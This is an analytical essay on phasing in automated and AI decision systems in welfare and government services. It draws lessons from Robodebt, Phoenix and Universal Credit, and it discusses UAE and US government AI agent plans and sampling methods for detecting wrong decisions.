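When only some offices use AI, offices can apply the same legal rule differently. Some variation is unavoidable, since human caseworkers already differ from office to office, but the unfairness becomes serious when outcomes diverge. If offices with AI wrongly refuse 6% of claims and the others 4%, people served by the first group are worse off because of where they live. The ministry can reduce the unfairness by publishing which offices use AI, why and until when, and by letting anyone served by those offices ask for a person to decide their case. Above all, once it discovers a fault, it should reopen every affected case, including those of people who never complained.

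### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how an error can persist through every stage of a rollout. The scheme used simple arithmetic, not AI. The welfare department compared the earnings people had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. If the figures didn't match and the person didn't supply payslips, it spread the annual income evenly over the year and demanded repayment of any benefits the person wouldn't have been entitled to at that averaged income. A student who earned A$13,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months in which she earned nothing, would have an averaged income of A$500 a fortnight. She would therefore appear to have hidden A$500 in every fortnight on benefits.

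A royal commission reported on the scheme in 2023. The scheme began with a pilot in 2015, when staff still did much of the work by hand. The department moved it online in July 2016 and expanded it rapidly from September. Before the scheme, the department pursued about 20,000 discrepancies a year. At the scheme's height, it sent about 20,000 letters a week.

Robodebt was expanded in stages, but the fault was in its income-averaging rule, which was the same at every stage. Government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging alone did not fit the law. A pilot that counted debts and savings could not reveal the fault, because every unanswered letter produced a debt and made the results look better.

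People were complaining loudly by early 2017, but the scheme ran for almost three more years. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended clearer letters and more help for recipients but did not settle whether averaging was lawful. Members of the appeals tribunal repeatedly set debts aside because averaging didn't prove them. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, and the department neither appealed them nor changed its practice. When one woman went to the Federal Court, the department recalculated her debt to zero before a judge could rule on it, which left the rule in place for everyone else.

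The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. The government could refund the money it had collected, but two young men had killed themselves after receiving debt demands. Their mothers gave evidence to the royal commission.

### Phoenix and Universal Credit

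Canada's Phoenix pay system went live in its last 67 departments and agencies only eight weeks after the first wave, and its managers had already cancelled the pilot. That interval covered about four paydays, which is enough time to notice that someone received no pay at all, but not to find most errors in overtime, promotions or parental leave. The government had also replaced about 1,200 pay-adviser posts with about 550 at a new centre, so it no longer had the staff to return to the old process.

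Public servants are unusually well placed to complain about pay errors, since they know roughly what they should earn and have unions behind them. Even so, complaints alone did not establish how widespread the errors were. Canada's auditor general recalculated the pay of a sample of employees and found that 62% had received the wrong amount at least once in the 2016–17 financial year. The managers could have done the same after the first wave of the rollout.

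Universal Credit came closest of the three programmes to having gates that worked. It combined six British benefits into one. The government had planned to open it to new claimants nationwide from October 2013 and to finish by 2017, but official reviewers raised serious concerns in early 2013 and ministers reset the programme. It started that April at one jobcentre near Manchester, for single people without children. A rebuilt online version began in one London borough in November 2014 and reached the last jobcentres in December 2018.

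This slow start kept most claimants on the older benefits while staff dealt with the early faults. But it also began with the simplest claims, from single people with no children, which gave little evidence of how the system would handle families with rent, childcare and irregular wages. *Rolling out Universal Credit* (National Audit Office, 2018) found that the department failed to pay about a quarter of new claims in full on time in 2017. Those payments were four weeks late on average, on top of a standard wait of about six weeks. The programme still expanded to about 50 jobcentres a month in late 2017.

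Charities and councils reported hardship. The department did not accept that Universal Credit had caused it, arguing that claimants could ask for a repayable advance. Claimants who had moved to Universal Credit generally couldn't return to the old benefits, and by 2018 the auditors saw no practical alternative to continuing with it.

### Why the number of appeals can stay flat while errors double

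A ministry might track the number of successful appeals to learn from complaints. In the hypothetical office below, an AI system doubles the number of wrong refusals but writes such clear and confident letters that fewer people appeal.

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals in a year | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong refusals | 500 | 1,000 |
| Share of wrongly refused people who appeal | 10% | 5% |
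| Appeals from wrongly refused people | 50 | 50 |
| Successful appeals, if 70% of these win | 35 | 35 |

The office would see 35 successful appeals in both years. Even before the AI arrived, the true number of wrong refusals was about 14 times the number of successful appeals. If an appeal takes six months, the office will also have almost no appeal results from the stage under review at a gate after three months.

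Appeals are still worth collecting because they can reveal kinds of error that nobody thought to test for. Tribunal members hearing Robodebt appeals identified the scheme's central fault years before the government admitted it. A ministry needs to read the reasons for successful appeals as well as count them. If two tribunals reject the same step in the AI's reasoning, the ministry should stop using that step everywhere until its lawyers have answered the objection. It should also link each appeal to the month of the original decision, so that it can use the final results of earlier stages at a later gate.

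### Deciding the same files again

The more reliable check is to decide a random sample of cases a second time. Two experienced caseworkers each decide the case from the original file, without seeing the AI's draft or the first decision, and a third settles any disagreement. The sample must include approvals, because almost nobody appeals against an overpayment, and people who didn't appeal, because they are missing from the tribunal's figures.

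The sample size depends on how small a difference the ministry wants to detect. A thousand files from each period would easily distinguish a 5% error rate from 10%. For an 80% chance of distinguishing 5% from 6% at the usual level of statistical significance, the ministry would need about 8,000 files from each period. At half an hour per file, reviewing all 16,000 would take 8,000 hours, or roughly a year's work for five full-time caseworkers. That is a lot of staff time for one region but little for a country that decides millions of claims.

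A simple random sample can also miss a serious error in a small group. Suppose 3% of claimants have irregular earnings, and the AI gets half of their claims wrong. A sample of 1,000 would include about 30 of these claimants and about 15 errors, which might go unnoticed among the ordinary mistakes. If the ministry drew a separate sample of 200 people with irregular earnings, it would find about 100 errors. Robodebt harmed people with irregular earnings in particular, so they are a natural group to sample separately.

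Having caseworkers decide cases again won't catch every error. Caseworkers who follow an unlawful instruction will reach the same decision as a system that follows it, so some reviewers should be lawyers from outside the ministry. The file may also be wrong or incomplete, so staff could phone a few hundred randomly chosen people, ask whether the facts in their files are right, and help those with a good case to appeal.

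Before the rollout, the ministry should measure the error rate of its human decisions in the same way. Otherwise it won't know whether a 5% error rate with AI is better or far worse than before.

### The Emirati two-year plan

In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced a phased, two-year plan to move half of federal services and operations to AI agents. The National reported that the cabinet would measure performance by speed of adoption, quality of implementation and mastery of AI in redesigning government work. Of these measures, only quality of implementation would show a rise in wrong decisions, and only if someone checked for them.

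The government launched its first four agents in May. They help with purchasing, tax auditing and technical support, and assist the staff who answer customers' questions, according to The National. These are mostly sensible first tasks, because the public usually deals with an official rather than directly with the agent. The tax agent, which helps to verify data, needs the closest attention. Robodebt also began with data matching, and if the system wrongly selects a taxpayer for an audit, there may be no decision to appeal.

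In June the business news site Zawya described the plan of the Ministry of Cabinet Affairs, which has four stages:

1. assessment and readiness
2. capability building
3. pilot deployment and the launch of specialised agents
4. full-scale rollout

The ministry aims to convert 75% of its operations, services and specialised functions, and it set up an award for its three best agents. The published stages set the order of the work but include no result that would stop it, so they aren't yet gates. An award for the official who finds the worst defect in a pilot would also be useful.

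Omar Al Olama, the minister for AI, described stronger safeguards in October. According to Gulf News' *UAE reveals AI ‘control tower’ as agents set to run government services*, every federal AI agent must connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions and reasoning, and both people and AI systems audit the agents continuously. He said the government had ruled out using agents for about 30% of services for now, because the risk of a mistake was higher than it would accept. The institution that deploys an agent is responsible for any harm to citizens.

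With these logs, officials should be able to find every case that a faulty agent handled, which the US veterans' health service could not do with its chat tools. But a log records what an agent did without showing whether the decision was right, and an AI auditor may make the same mistakes as the agent. The control tower would be much more useful if it also selected random cases for people to decide again.

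Al Olama called agent decisions that would affect someone's livelihood a "red line." If officials interpret that line broadly, it would exclude a system like Robodebt. Someone can lose a job because a work permit arrives late, even if no agent refused it.

Some emirates are moving faster than the federal government. Dubai's electricity and water authority converted 16 of its 21 services to "AI-enhanced, autonomous" ones in less than 90 days, according to *UAE harnesses AI to deliver proactive, autonomous government services* (2026), a report from the state news agency WAM. Abu Dhabi's TAMM platform renews certain licences automatically. Automatic renewal suggests a useful limit for other services, where an AI agent could approve requests by itself but would have to refer every refusal to a person. Its mistakes would then cost the state money or let through a licence that should have expired,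 but they would less often leave citizens without something they were owed.

### One assistant and one platform for the whole country

In November 2026 the Emirati cabinet reviewed plans for Mira, an assistant that will carry out government transactions for people who describe what they need in ordinary words. It will be available to all users of federal services from March 2027, according to WAM's *UAE Cabinet, chaired by Mohammed bin Rashid, approves the UAE Government Concierge* (2026). The first services include passports, residence permits, education and health appointments. Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI agent Mira can carry out govt services for you* (2026) reported that others would follow in phases and that officials expected all government services to be on the platform before the end of 2027.

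Mira's rollout is therefore staged by task, but apparently not by population. If its passport service has a defect in March, anyone who renews a passport through it could encounter the defect. If services join at a steady pace from March to December and a certain kind of error takes six months to surface, about 60% of services will have joined by the time officials learn of the error from the first ones.

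Mira won't make a payment without the user's approval, which limits one kind of harm. Approval protects people less when they don't know what they are missing. If people describe their situation and Mira suggests the wrong service, they may never learn that another would have helped them more. They haven't been refused anything, so they have nothing to appeal. To detect such omissions, officials would need to have specialists review a sample of conversations and identify which services each person should have heard about.

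People can still use the existing channels for services that Mira does not yet offer. The government would have a better fallback if it also kept those channels open for a while after each service joined Mira, with enough staff to handle a sudden return of users.

The cabinet also approved FedAI, a single platform on which federal bodies can develop, run and share agents. Seventeen partners had joined it by 27 November, according to The National's *Sheikh Hamdan oversees expansion of government AI ecosystem as 17 partners join* (2026). The government wants to run at least 90% of its agentic models and systems on its own secure infrastructure, which could let it control when each update goes out. But sharing agents spreads their defects, and every ministry could lose access at once if the platform's common gateway failed.

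One of the strategy's targets is to improve the quality and accuracy of government output by 90%. If that means removing nine out of ten errors, an office that now gets 5% of decisions wrong would have to reach 0.5%. Nobody can verify such an improvement without first re-deciding a sample of today's cases to measure the current error rate.

*Governing with agentic AI*, by the OECD's working group on agentic AI in government, points to a further difficulty for appeals. It uses a definition under which such systems generally consist of several coordinated agents that divide up tasks and pursue a goal over an extended period. If one agent misreads a payslip, a second calculates income from it and a third drafts the refusal, the letter may show only the last step. To dispute the refusal, a claimant needs to know which facts and rules led to it. The group's members come from governments with different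 laws and administrative traditions, and they don't expect agentic AI to develop identically in each. Few complaints in a country where people seldom appeal would therefore be poor evidence of how well a system would work in a country where they often do.

### A chat window for every employee

The US military opened its chat platform, GenAI.mil, to nearly its whole workforce at once. At launch, the platform mainly helped staff write, search and analyse, and it had no authority to make decisions about citizens. In his launch email, defence secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that he expected every member of the department to log in, learn the platform and build it into their work immediately (Lopez, 2025, *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*). Some employees at first suspected that the invitation was a cybersecurity test. The platform displays reminders to double-check its answers.

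The protection that reminder gives depends on the task. A sergeant who asks for a better-worded email can see whether the result is good, but an official who asks for a summary of a 200-page file can check it only by reading the file, which is the work the tool was meant to save. If a benefits office gave its caseworkers the same kind of access, errors could get into its decisions even if the office had never formally chosen to use AI for them. The office would need to record which decisions the tool had contributed to and include those in its samples.

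Oversight did not keep up with access. By February 2026, two months after the launch, the Pentagon's office for the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026), an article on findings by the US government's auditors.

The Pentagon's experience also shows that a public body can lose a supplier for reasons unrelated to the quality of its model. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) describes the department's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use. The department designated the company a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove its products from national security systems, and a federal judge later ruled those actions illegal. A benefits ministry that depended on one model could face the same sort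 of interruption overnight.

The US Army has been more cautious with AI that takes actions. Its cyber command started developing agents for a few roles in April 2026 and has since added more. The commander said in October that people still checked all of the agents' work and that the command would gradually give the agents more autonomy as they proved reliable, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026).

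### The two safety cases in a benefits ministry

The case for a staged rollout assumes that a serious defect will become apparent within the stage, which is the hardest premise to defend in public administration. Having reviewers decide cases again can reveal errors that are visible in the file. Detecting errors that appear only in the annual accounts, or when a person's circumstances change, requires a longer stage or a holdback group.

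A ministry can do more than a grid company to make the harm bearable. It can keep paying people while it reviews a refusal, and postpone debt collection until a person has checked the debt. Australia instead made recipients disprove the debts. The ministry will not recover everything it pays to people who turn out not to qualify, but at least the state that chose to run the trial bears that cost.

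The first offices or claimants also have to resemble those that follow. Universal Credit's first claimants did not, so a ministry should include some complicated cases from the start, with extra staff to check them. Someone needs the power to stop the rollout when the evidence is bad, including evidence that the system is unlawful. In Australia, neither the lawyers who advised against averaging nor the tribunals that rejected it could stop the scheme. An independent ombudsman or auditor with access to the samples and appeal decisions could hold that power.

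The one strong argument for simultaneous rollout in this sector is that a new rule must take effect everywhere at once, but the law seldom requires the same of the software that applies it. When parliament changes a tax rate from 1 April, the ministry can put the new rate into both the old system and the AI system, so that everyone gets it on that day, and still extend the AI office by office.

Running past claims through the system before launch can show how it handles known kinds of case under known rules. But past decisions include mistakes, and a system that repeats them will still match the record. For example, a system tested against Robodebt's debt calculations would have scored perfectly by reproducing the scheme's faulty income averaging.

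A ministry can recalculate payments and refund money, but the number of wrong decisions can overwhelm the people who correct them. Suppose a ministry decides 100,000 claims a week, and a defect makes it wrongly refuse an extra 1%. If the ministry takes ten weeks to notice, 10,000 people need a new decision. If they all appealed, a tribunal that can hear 500 extra cases a week would take 20 weeks to hear them. The ministry could correct the decisions much faster by reopening the cases itself, but it would first have to admit the fault.

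A ministry also can't show that a shared defect is unlikely by testing only the software. Robodebt's calculations worked as officials had designed them to. An AI system that consistently applied an unlawful rule would pass every reliability test, and the more offices used it, the more people would have to appeal.
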